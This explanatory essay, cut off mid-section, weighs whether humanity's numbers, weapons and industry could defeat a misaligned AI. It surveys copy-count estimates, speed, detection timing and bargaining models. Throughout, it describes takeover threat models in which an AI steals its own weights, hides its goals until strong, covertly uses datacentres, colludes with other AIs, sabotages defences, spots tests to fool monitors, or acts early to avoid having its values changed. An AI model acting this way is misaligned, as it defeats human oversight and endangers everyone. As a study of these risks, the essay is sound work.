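# Could Humanity's Numbers, Weapons and Industry Defeat a Misaligned AI?

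## What the objection says and what would count as winning

Some AI researchers warn that a future AI could take control of the world from people or kill everyone. A common objection is that people would win because of their material advantage. They number about eight billion and, on this view, control the armies, nuclear weapons, power stations, factories and territory, as well as the computers an AI would run on. Critics of the objection think a capable enough AI could win anyway.

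A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. It might spend years doing useful work inside a company. It becomes a rogue AI when it acts outside the control of the people responsible for it, for instance by copying itself onto machines they don't know about. A takeover happens if AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against people's will, whether or not anyone dies.

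Many people made the objection in the autumn of 2026, after a public row about extinction. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes how the row began. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10%, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that this estimate was "not unreasonable".

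The columnist Rich Lowry answered within days in The Daily News' *Will AI destroy humanity?* (2026): "If it lacks physical agency, AI could presumably be unplugged or contained." He added that people who have seen the *Terminator* films are unlikely to give a computer custody of nuclear weapons. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* that people who predict doom seem to know "not the slightest thing about how war works". He said he had never seen one of them explain with any sophistication how a superintelligent machine would get from having a motive to killing every human being.

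### The five claims

People tend to state the objection in one breath, but it contains five claims:

1. Humans outnumber the AI.
2. Humans hold the weapons, nuclear ones included.
3. The AI depends on power and hardware that humans supply.
4. People can switch the AI off.
5. Humans live in so many places that killing or subduing all of them is very hard.

Any of these claims could be true while the others are false, and each supports the objection in a different way. Numbers matter because people can serve as soldiers, mechanics and witnesses, and because a large population can take heavy losses and carry on. The size of humanity's lead in numbers depends on what one counts, since critics count every running copy of an AI as a worker.

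Steckler (2026), a former US Army company commander, gives the most concrete defence of the claim about weapons in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*. He recalls being responsible for roughly $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. In his judgment, a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with full control of the internet and the power grid, because soldiers guard and operate the equipment and most of it has no internet connection. He considers three ways an AI could get around this, which are to seize the existing arsenal, build its own, or persuade or frighten commanders into not fighting. His example mainly addresses the first. Steckler grants that no single obstacle is insurmountable and rests his case on how many the AI would have to overcome. That argument works better if the obstacles are separate, because otherwise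 one ability, such as being very good at persuading officers, could remove several at once.

A different sort of argument is that AI depends on human labour. A writer for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argued that an AI which killed the people who run the grid and make its chips would destroy the system that keeps it going. Much of the knowledge this work requires is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job. The AI might work it all out for itself, but it would have to test that knowledge before relying on it to survive. If this is right, the AI would have a strong reason to wait, but that doesn't mean it would lose when it finally acted.

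*Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on explaining AI risk to policymakers, reports that its title was one of the main questions staff asked during a visit to the British Foreign Office. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the question in *Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that the most powerful AIs run in corporate datacentres and that companies don't like turning off their revenue. When companies caught AIs planning to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the companies found reasons to dismiss each incident and left the models running. This reply is about companies' willingness to shut AIs down, which can change fast. A government under open attack would care much less about a company's revenue, so the reply is strongest before anyone is sure there is a problem. Researchers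 have also studied cutting the power to whole regions, which applies the same idea but would do far more damage.

The usual wording of the dispersal argument comes from Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he wrote that humans are "simply too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for an AI to wipe out. But this was the hypothesis his team set out to test, and the team concluded that extinction would be very hard for an AI to cause but not impossible.

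### Munroe's robot apocalypse

In 2012, Randall Munroe gave an early, popular and comic version of the objection in *Robot Apocalypse*, his answer to a reader who asked how long humanity would last if the robots rose up. Munroe draws the webcomic *xkcd* and once worked on robots at NASA, where, in his experience, they never worked properly. He imagined every existing machine turning on people at once, with no new technology.

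Smithsonian Magazine's *Why You Should Stop Worrying About the Robot Apocalypse* reassures readers by relaying an argument that existing machines could do only limited damage. Laboratory robots would charge at closed doors and fall over. Factory robots are bolted to the floor and could hurt only people within arm's reach. Cars are more dangerous, because Americans drive about three trillion miles a year at an average of 30 miles an hour, which puts roughly ten million occupied cars on the road at any moment. But drivers would still have a steering wheel and a parking brake, and parked cars can't see where they are going. Some military drones would do real damage until they ran out of fuel and missiles, while many others would bump around inside their hangars.

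Robots have improved since then, and some cars can now sense their surroundings. The bigger limit on the piece as evidence is its premise that the machines attack blindly, without doing research, recruiting helpers or choosing their moment. Munroe's machines are mostly ridiculous, but they become a mortal danger in the one case where they deceive people. He notes that only people can launch nuclear weapons, but the computers that inform them could give them false information. Some people would obey a false order, though others would ignore it.

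Munroe then finds some hope in physics. A nuclear explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that wrecks electronics. People and computers tend to be in the same places, so the machines can't bomb people without also hitting computers. A few lucky human strikes in the upper atmosphere might destroy the machines almost completely, even if, he adds, the machines had already "doomed our civilization".

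### What counts as winning

Whether that last outcome is a victory depends on what humanity was trying to achieve. It might want to avoid extinction, to keep political control so that people and their governments still decide what happens, or to shut the AI down with losses it can bear. Munroe's humans survive and get rid of the machines, but suffer ruinous losses. Reporters at Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, found the same range of meanings for "doom". Some people who estimate its probability mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

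An argument against extinction may do little to show that humanity would stay in control. Dispersal is the clearest example. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. This is a serious reason to doubt extinction, but hardly any reason to think humanity would keep its governments, since 800,000 survivors scattered over the planet would have no working state and no way to contest control of anything. Vermeer's team knew this and said that societal collapse alone "was not enough" for their purposes. Marcus also asks how every last person would die, but his critics could fail to answer him and still be right that humanity would lose.

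The claim that an AI needs human workers suggests that a sensible AI would keep people alive, at least for a while. But a population that mines, builds and repairs on an AI's orders has already lost political control. If anything, depending on human labor gives the AI a motive to rule people.

Whether switching the AI off would count as winning depends heavily on timing. Turning off one datacentre in the first week would count as winning in every sense. Turning off a continent's electricity might also stop an AI that has spread, but it would stop hospitals, water pumps and food distribution too. Munroe's remark about people and computers sharing the same places also applies here, because humans could not bomb the machines without hitting themselves.

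### Whether an AI would attack is a separate matter

Writers who doubt the danger often give two arguments together. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) first says that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. He then says that if it did attack, people would have many tools to fight back with. The second argument, about who would win, matters only if the first is wrong, so it can't draw support from the first and has to rest on facts about weapons, logistics and skill.

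Franzen's tools include other AIs that are about as powerful as the attacker and loyal to people. This is a reasonable hope, but it goes beyond material advantage. It amounts to conceding that humans might need help from machines, and it depends on those AIs really being loyal.

The two questions are easy to confuse because some observations bear on both. Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, complained that people wrongly equate intelligence with dominance. According to The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, he pointed out that even among humans the smartest are not the ones in charge. As a point about motive, this means clever beings need not want power. It could also mean that cleverness often isn't enough to get power for those who do want it, which would support the objection.

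Vermeer treated whether an AI would attack as a separate question and asked only whether it could succeed. He assumed a hostile AI for the sake of argument, which doesn't require thinking one is likely. The two questions are connected in one way, since an AI that expected to lose might decide not to attack, or to wait.

### Capability, detection and dependence

How well the objection holds up depends mostly on three variables. One is the capability gap between the AI and its human opponents. A human-level AI can do roughly any work a skilled person can do at a computer. A superintelligence is far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work, including strategy and research. The most important gap in a conflict is in strategic capability, the ability to turn planning, research, persuasion and hacking into power over opponents. An AI with enough of this ability might gain a decisive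 strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all its opponents together. An AI with that advantage wins by definition, so proponents of the objection have to argue that humanity's material advantage would keep the AI from gaining it.

In an interview with Science Focus, Paul Scharre, who writes about AI and war, asks, "could chimpanzees win a war against humans?" He clearly has a very wide gap in intelligence in mind. The comparison is a bit unfair to the objection's proponents, because humans also outnumber chimpanzees and have better weapons. Critics would answer that humans got both advantages by being cleverer.

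The psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander discussed how wide the gap could become in an exchange of open letters. Pinker objected to treating intelligence as a quantity of power. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that can know only what observation and experiment have taught it. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that each generation of models has been more intelligent than the last and that nobody has a compelling argument for progress stopping just short of human ability. He noted that Pinker had been doubting further progress since 2019, and that an OpenAI model had since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about how fluids flow. Alexander's argument is much stronger on whether AI will surpass people at mental work. But Pinker's point about experiments still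 holds, and it matters in a war because an AI may need to test a weapon or a factory before relying on it, and tests take time and leave traces.

Traces matter because of the second variable, the time of detection. Detection is early if people discover that an AI is hostile while they can still stop it easily. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) quotes, with some disbelief, the darker ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In that ending, early detection never happens. A superintelligence waits until people think they have solved the problem of aligning it. It cures most diseases and ends poverty. For about three months it covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and in mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, then sends drones after the survivors in bunkers and submarines. An invented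 scenario is not evidence that events would go this way, but this one shows why critics are unmoved by a list of humanity's present advantages. By the time the AI attacks, it has factories and power of its own, and there is hardly any fighting because nobody knew there was an enemy.

The third variable is how far people depend on AI. Switching off AI systems that only draft letters would be a nuisance, but it could be a disaster if they run the grid, the factories and the supply of ammunition. By then the systems may also be close to physical self-sufficiency, the ability to keep their power, chips and machines running without human labour. Steckler disagrees most with the critics on this point. He quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who imagines governments and militaries coming to depend fully on AI systems, which could then seize power. He replies that the US military has over two million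 troops and an enormous stock of crewed equipment, and takes decades to change.

These variables also affect one another. A more capable AI is better at hiding, which delays detection, and more useful, so people hand it more of their work. The owners of a human-level AI could probably defeat it by cutting its power if they caught it before it had copied itself elsewhere and their country used AI mainly for paperwork. A superintelligence that nobody suspects might not have to fight at all if it already runs the economy. Proponents and critics disagree mostly about the cases between these two, and about how soon the first situation could turn into the second.

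## Whether humans would outnumber the AI

Humanity's eight billion people might not outnumber a misaligned AI, because an AI is software, and anyone with enough computers can run many copies of it at once. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, calculated how many copies could run in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He set superintelligence aside to ask whether AIs with roughly human abilities could win by having a population that rivals humanity's.

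### Karnofsky's calculation

Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained the first human-level AI already has the machines to run an enormous number of copies.

Karnofsky took his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which uses comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computing a human-level AI would need. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running about 300 million copies for a year each.

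That is over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google. But it is only 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, so people would still outnumber the copies by more than ten to one at this stage. Karnofsky called that number a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and research ways to run on less computing power, which might take their number into the billions.

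His assumptions put human-level AI at around 2036. They set the compute needed to run it at a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and the compute needed to train it at about ten times what she expected to be available by then. Oddly, the less compute human-level AI takes to train, the smaller its first population, because fewer machines are left to run it on. *Counting AGIs*, an essay that compares several such estimates, projects that the largest possible training run will be about 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 and won't reach 10³⁰ until 2034. With 10²⁷ FLOP for training and Karnofsky's figure for running compute, the result falls to about 300,000 copies running for a year each.

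### How many copies today's computers could run

A more direct method is to look at the computers companies already use to serve customers. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimated that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for this purpose (the H100 is a standard Nvidia AI chip). Those chips could produce roughly 19 trillion tokens a day with GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time. A token is about three quarters of a word.

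The harder step is deciding how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at around 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in eight hours. But on software tasks set by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on work that takes a person an hour. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The table keeps OpenAI's 2025 computers fixed and changes only the number of tokens counted as a day of human work.

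| What one worker needs | Workers those computers could run |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, an estimate for the human brain | about 100,000 |
| 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, Karnofsky's figure | about 1 million |
| 8 million tokens per working day | 2.4 million |
| 800,000 tokens per working day | 24 million |
| 240,000 tokens per working day | 80 million |

The estimated number of AI workers can vary by a factor of 800 with the same number of chips, and later estimates haven't narrowed that range much. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) puts OpenAI's potential workforce at between 2 million and 200 million researchers, assuming that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as current systems do. A blogger's estimate in *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) is only 6.8 million for the whole world, partly because it allows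 each worker nearly 3 million tokens a day. All of these figures apply only to tasks the AI can already do, so they don't mean that OpenAI could replace millions of employees.

The AIs that critics worry about most might also need more computing power per copy. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out that the same computing power could run one very complicated mind or a vast number of simple ones. A company that uses its computing power for the most capable AI it can build will have fewer copies than if it ran a simpler one.

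Still, the AI population could grow much faster than a human one. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the number of copies could rise about 25-fold in a year if nobody made the AI any smarter. More efficient software would multiply the number by about 10, and additional computing would multiply it by another 2.5. At that rate, 7 million copies would become over 4 billion in two years. A rogue AI might get the efficiency gains by doing its own research, but it couldn't count on the additional computing, which comes from chip factories and datacentres that people build and run.

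Epoch AI's central estimate is that OpenAI could run about 7 million AI workers, so working-age people would outnumber them by about 700 to one. This is probably the wrong comparison for many of the things a rogue AI would do, because most people aren't hackers, virologists or AI researchers. The leading AI companies employ around 10,000 people in total, and 7 million AI workers would outnumber them by 700 to one. A rogue AI could also move all its copies to whichever problem mattered most that week, while farmers and nurses couldn't retrain as security engineers that quickly.

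### Speed and coordination

Critics argue that each copy should count for more than one person, because it thinks faster and works better with the others. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has claimed that AI works 10 to 100 times faster than people, on the grounds that a model reads a page in a couple of seconds and writes one in about 20. *Wouldn't humans triumph over a rogue AI*, an answer page from the volunteer project AISafety.info, quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch as saying that transistors can fire about 10 million times faster than brain cells, so digital minds might eventually see people as something like plants or rocks.

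Token speed is a better guide to the speed of current systems than transistor speed, since GPT-5 probably needs at least 100 billion operations to produce a single token. Leading agents in early 2026 produced about 100 tokens a second, compared with about 8 for human thought. This twelvefold advantage roughly matches the bottom of Amodei's range. But an AI may need more tokens than a person to do the same job. At 100 tokens a second, GPT-5 would take between 17 minutes and nearly three hours to do an hour of human work, based on its token use on the METR tasks. This estimate is rough because it combines figures for different models, but it suggests that a large advantage in the speed of producing text can mostly disappear in finished work.

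There is also a risk of counting speed twice. Epoch AI's 7 million is total output divided by one person's output. If each copy worked ten times as fast as a person, those 7 million workers would be 700,000 copies, and multiplying the 7 million by ten would count their speed again. Amodei, by contrast, counts copies. Fortune (2026) reports his prediction that by about 2027 companies will be able to run millions of them at superhuman speed, and that number can be multiplied by speed. His better-known "country of geniuses" with 50 million people, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), is a thought experiment about national security, not a measurement.

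Speed helps most with work that can't be divided up. If every step of a plan depends on the previous one, ten slow thinkers won't finish it sooner than one, but a fast thinker will. This would give an AI a large advantage in a cyberattack, where the defenders might need an hour just to get the right people on a call. The advantage would be much smaller when the AI had to wait for a cell culture to grow or a shipment to arrive, as Pinker's point about experiments suggests.

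Human numbers help only if people act together. According to AISafety.info, copies of one AI could inspect each other's thoughts, and because each would know that the others reason as it does, they might follow a common plan without communicating. People in different countries, by contrast, have rival interests and can't read each other's minds.

This is an advantage if the copies share goals. Identical software doesn't guarantee shared goals, since an AI's goals might depend partly on its instructions or on what it has been working on. Copies also share weaknesses. A trick that fools one may fool all of them, and people who capture one can experiment on it as often as they like. If the copies do need to communicate, their messages have to cross networks that people can monitor.

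Karnofsky compares the AIs to the population before a revolution, which mostly avoids doomed attacks but quickly starts fighting when it sees a chance. Their human opponents could do the same. An open attack on everyone would give almost everyone a reason to cooperate, which few human wars do. The AIs' advantage in coordination is therefore probably largest before an attack, while people are still arguing about whether there is a threat.

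### Electricity, chips and hands

Every copy needs hardware and power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's computing at 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, drawing 1.9 gigawatts, or a little over a kilowatt per chip. If 480,000 chips support 7 million workers, each worker needs about 77 watts, no more than an incandescent light bulb. If they support only 100,000 workers, each needs about five kilowatts, as much as four average American homes.

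At the lower figure, Karnofsky's 300 million copies would need about 23 gigawatts. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that AI would use 60 gigawatts worldwide by the end of 2027, so the copies could fit on computers people already plan to build. At the higher figure, they would need 1.5 terawatts, more than the forecast's 1.35 terawatts for total US generating capacity. Better chips would reduce both numbers. The post *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference demand* identifies tokens per unit of useful work as the poorly measured quantity here, which also makes the head counts so uncertain.

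Needing this much hardware also makes the copies vulnerable. Karnofsky concedes that if people knew what was happening, they could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. He thinks the AIs would therefore want a "headquarters" that people wouldn't or couldn't shut down. Human allies might rent servers for them, or the AIs might secretly use a company's datacentre while making it look busy with ordinary work. Building fewer AIs wouldn't necessarily remove the danger, because the unused computers would still exist. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", since a single AI that got loose could copy itself onto any machines it managed to hack or rent. It would have many to target, because most of the world's AI computing is outside the top companies, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs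 don't use most AI compute*.

A count of AI copies also doesn't measure what they can do physically. Three hundred million copies would outnumber the US armed forces by more than a hundred to one, but none of them could carry a rifle or replace a transformer without a robot or a human helper. Lanchester's law, a formula that weighs numbers against fighting skill, describes forces that can shoot at each other. Karnofsky himself compares the AIs to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who attack civilisation using only the internet. This describes a threat from hacking, fraud, research and persuasion well, but it doesn't explain how the people on the other planet would hold a city.

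### Whether other AIs would fight for humans

Proponents can accept everything above and answer that humans will have AIs too. In a 2016 post, to which Muehlhauser (2016) responded in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, Yann LeCun argued, half joking, that a specialised AI built to destroy a hostile general one would win if both had equal computing resources. That condition is important, and the balance of resources would often favour the defenders. Suppose one AI escapes and gets hold of 1,000 H100s. The argument from copying then supports humanity, because on Epoch AI's central estimate the escaped AI could run about 15,000 workers, while loyal AIs on OpenAI's computers alone would outnumber them by nearly 500 to one.

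Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) makes the most detailed case for this reply. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the *AI 2027* scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings. He estimates that cleaner air, rapid testing and stronger immune systems could together cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20. Software developers with capable AIs could find their own bugs before release. A personal AI only slightly less intelligent than a super-persuader could warn its owner about manipulation.

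Buterin thinks a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already has a comfortable position, though he doesn't promise that humans would win cleanly. He also names three conditions: the leading AI must not control everyone's local security forces, be able to hack all their defences at once, or dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that in the scenario's darker ending nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), a discussion of the essay, he agreed that a friendly rival AI could prepare countermeasures in time, but doubted that one would exist. He thinks a six-month lead is probably too much for the defenders to overcome. He would feel better if several companies were within three months of the leader, but expects that making an AI trustworthy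 would set a company back by more than that. Tom Davidson, who has also estimated AI populations, disagreed about the six months. He thinks defenders who are half a year behind could still be in time, because building factories and weapons takes years. His argument is stronger against an AI that needs new industry than against one that can win by hacking or persuading people.

Shared training could turn apparent defenders into attackers. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in the same discussion that even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data. If those methods produce the same flaw everywhere, buying AIs from several companies protects less than it seems to. In *AI 2027* the best AIs are also allied with each other, so they could build poor defences or leave out the one that mattered. Davidson answered that people could catch them.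 A company could ask its AI and human experts to each list the 50 most promising defensive projects, and treat a good idea missing from the AI's list as evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo doubts that this would settle anything, because experts always disagree about priorities and a missing project would look like an ordinary difference of opinion.

AIs with different goals might also collude. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, thought that several misaligned superintelligences would probably work together to overthrow humanity and divide what they won. A commenter called GideonF argued that one of the AIs could do better by helping humanity, since three AIs that took over together might get a third each, while humans could offer one of them, say, 80% of everything. Thane Ruthenis replied that people couldn't enforce such a deal, and the AI would betray them once they were no longer useful.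 That objection seems right for superintelligences that have nothing to fear from people, but it's less convincing for AIs near human level, which would also have trouble trusting each other and might still need human factories and legal protection.

Karnofsky objects that the balance-of-power idea assumes AIs will side with their owners. If they side with each other, the balance depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. The case therefore depends on what has gone wrong. Loyal AIs have an excellent chance against one escaped copy of an otherwise trustworthy model, but if the model itself is flawed, the millions of copies that were supposed to be on humanity's side share the flaw.

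*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* notes that even a loyal defensive AI has to obey the law, while a rogue can break into servers, steal money and blackmail people. A private security company couldn't chase it across other people's computers, and a police force would have to stop at the border. But the defenders would have lawful access to money, staff and the authorities, which might be worth more once governments took the threat seriously. The post also argues that an attacker needs to win in only one area if that area is sufficient for takeover. This is true almost by definition, and the disagreement is about whether any such area exists. Buterin thinks good defences could block most such routes to takeover. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people will build these defences in advance, and replied to this kind of optimism by asking why nobody had already made an AI that talks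 people out of psychosis brought on by other AIs.

Relying on friendly AIs is also hard to combine with switching the AI off. Cutting the power to datacentres would stop the loyal AIs along with the hostile ones, and a rogue AI hidden on a few machines elsewhere might then face only humans. A government could keep some datacentres running for defence, but it would first have to work out which of its AIs it could trust.

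## Whether a smarter opponent would start a fight it could lose

Critics of this comparison of armies reply that a capable AI wouldn't start a war while it was weak. It would do useful work, find allies, hide copies of itself and gather money and hardware, and it would fight openly only once it expected to win. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, says that a superintelligent adversary "will not offer a fair fight" and would make itself indispensable or undetectable until it could strike decisively. The essay adds that lying low until a chance comes is such an obvious strategy that even fairly unintelligent humans manage it.

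If this is right, a count of today's soldiers and tanks describes the balance of forces at a time when the AI wouldn't attack. The AI's weak points might also be gone by the time anyone looked for them. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that before its operators noticed it had escaped, an AI might have asked a rogue state to host it in a datacentre or worked out how to run smaller copies of itself on stolen computers.

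The argument also gives a rough test for stories in which people win. If the AI loses through a mistake that a clever person in its position would have avoided, the story is probably unrealistic. Munroe's robots, which all attack at once with no preparation, fail this test. But critics can overuse it to dismiss almost any scenario in which the AI loses, even though clever people do start wars they should have postponed.

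MIRI expects the wait to be short. It asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people, or about 200 years of thought a week. MIRI concedes that such a nation couldn't invent things 10,000 times faster, since experiments take time. It thinks the AI would plan carefully and simulate a great deal, as space probe designers do because each real test is so expensive, and would favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which allow faster experiments. This partly answers Pinker's point about experiments. But the 10,000 figure comes from transistor speed, and current systems' advantage in token speed is closer to twelvefold.

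### The winning move nobody can foresee

Marcus complained that nobody explains how the AI would win. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people shouldn't expect to know. As Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, they compare the conflict to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. The cavalry officers could not have listed the weapons about to kill them. Transformer's *Book Review* reports a similar comparison with Aztecs facing guns. Their book calls the choice of a weapon to use against humanity "a hard call" and then suggests various technologies. In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk finds all of them fantastical in some way, but warns readers against getting stuck on the implausibility of one scenario, because there are many routes and the AI needs only one.

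This argument is a good reply to someone who has blocked five routes and concludes that there are no others, but it is much weaker evidence that an open route exists. People can predict that a chess engine will beat them without predicting its moves because they have watched engines win many games, whereas nobody has watched an AI conquer anything. Even an engine can lose if it starts with too few pieces. In the cavalry comparison, the modern army also starts with its guns and factories, but a rogue AI would have to get them without anyone stopping it.

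MIRI argues more carefully that ignorance of the details doesn't make good and bad outcomes equally likely, just as having two possible results doesn't give a lottery player a 50% chance of winning. This is correct, but it applies to proponents and critics alike. The AI's chance of finding a winning move depends on how capable it is and what people have left undefended.

### When people find out

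The time of detection matters so much here that it helps to take three cases separately.

In the best case, people test the model or examine its internals in the laboratory and discover that it is hostile before it has run unsupervised. They can then delete the model or decline to run it, and humanity's numbers and weapons have nothing to do with the outcome.

In the worst case, people discover that an AI is misaligned after it has copied itself widely, hidden its purposes and made allies, some sympathetic and some naive. Critics think force would be of little use by then. An AI clever enough to require a military response could probably avoid provoking one, or hide where a military can't find it.

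In a case between these two, the AI has escaped, or is trying to, but still runs in a few known datacentres on electricity that people supply. Humanity's material advantage could be decisive here, because even a smarter opponent would find it hard to stop a missile already heading for the building. Critics think this case is unlikely because the AI would have to be strong enough that stopping it takes an army, yet too weak to avoid a military attack. They also doubt that governments would act well, expecting some to find reasons to do nothing and others to argue among themselves. MIRI expects any shutdown to become more expensive as the economy grows more dependent on AI.

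The middle case may be wider, partly because escape is difficult. A company can let a model read most of human knowledge and talk to millions of people without giving it access to its own weights, and most of the company's employees couldn't carry the weights out either. A model might therefore be dangerous long before it could escape.

The length of that period was the main issue in a long exchange of comments under *The Problem*. The essay says that AI far surpasses people at a task soon after it can do the task at all. A commenter objected that this was false for chess, Go, essays and code. A defender of the essay agreed that the claim was exaggerated, since chess programs took about 40 years to go from comparable with humans to far better, and Go programs took about eight. One critic argued that if AIs with broad human-level skills also existed for several years before superintelligence,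 everyone would see that AI was a huge deal. Researchers could study when misalignment appears, and could use the weaker AIs for safety research and for work they didn't trust a superintelligence to do. One participant estimated that a three-year window would make takeover about a third as likely. These people still took the danger seriously, and one of them put the chance of takeover at about 35%.

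Another participant replied with a story about a dragon. A city that raises a baby dragon learns how to handle a baby dragon. Once the dragon is strong enough to burn the city, those methods must work the first time, whether it took a day to grow up or ten years. This seems right as an argument about trusting an AI, because slow growth doesn't remove the moment when the methods first face an AI that could win. It is less useful for predicting who would win a fight, because if somebody has recognised the dragon for what it is, a city with ten years' notice can build better defences or kill it while it is small.

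Part of this dispute arises because the two sides measure the middle case differently. Critics tend to think of it as a range of capability, and their opponents as a number of years. AIs that improved themselves fast enough would pass through even a wide range in weeks, but a narrow range could last for years if progress stalled while AIs were within it.

### Why an AI might move too soon

Proponents can reply that hiding takes skill, time and luck. In a story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an AI called Sable slips past its safeguards, steals its own weights, runs an unmonitored copy and gets access to biology laboratories. Kraus reads the story as a list of places where people could have stopped it. Researchers could have been more worried when Sable began thinking in a language they couldn't interpret. The company and the laboratories could have had better security. Cheap AI models could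 read a stronger model's memories, outputs and emails all day, looking for signs of a plot. This monitoring is less useful if the stronger model can tell when people are testing it, as some now can.

Kraus also finds it implausible that nobody in the story suspects an AI. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet its makers do no real safety testing. The public row over extinction in the autumn of 2026 supports him, though attention to AI in general may not help anyone notice one particular escape.

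Some AIs may also have good reasons not to wait. *Preparing for a warning shot* points out that a model might expect its developers to change its values before it became capable of takeover, and so make a clumsy attempt before they did. Its abilities might also be uneven, so that it was brilliant at hacking but poor at judging people, and didn't realize it. *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?* adds that if each new model has somewhat different goals, a model that waits only leaves the future to a successor that doesn't share its own. An AI that expects to be replaced next month might prefer a 5% chance of success to none.

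Early attempts may well be misjudged, because if many models are estimating their chances of winning, the first to act will tend to be one that has overestimated them. Better monitoring has a drawback with more careful models. A strategic AI that expects people to catch it will wait longer, so its eventual attempt is more likely to work.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that failures would help much. "Superintelligences don't give warning shots," they write in *Will there be warning shots?*, another page of their book's supplement. Any disaster that people survived would come from a much less capable AI, and companies could draw the wrong lesson from it. After an attack with an AI-designed disease, for example, they might say the world urgently needed a better AI to defend against pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that COVID did not lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more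 dangerous, even though a laboratory leak was a possible cause. They allow that officials who were already prepared could use a small AI disaster to stop the race to superintelligence, much as some American officials used the attacks of September 11 to pursue an invasion of Iraq they already wanted.

But even if politicians learn nothing from a failed attack, it has the immediate benefit of exposing the AI that made it. If other models share its training and goals, their owners would also have a specific reason to inspect them, so an impatient AI could spoil the plans of a more patient one.

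### Goldstein's bargaining model

Instead of hiding or attacking, the AI could make a deal. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein analyzes this option using a standard theory of war between states. In the theory, two sides want shares of a pot of resources. If they fight, the winner takes the pot, but the war destroys part of it. There is therefore always some way to divide the pot that both sides would prefer to war, provided that they agree about the odds of winning and can trust each other to keep the bargain.

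Goldstein treats the losses from war as a fraction of the pot, but the arithmetic is easier if the pot is worth 1 and each side loses a fixed 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. Suppose the AI would win with probability 0.2. Fighting is then worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to the AI and 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 to humans. Any deal that gives the AI between 0.1 and 0.3 and leaves the rest to humans is better for both than a war.

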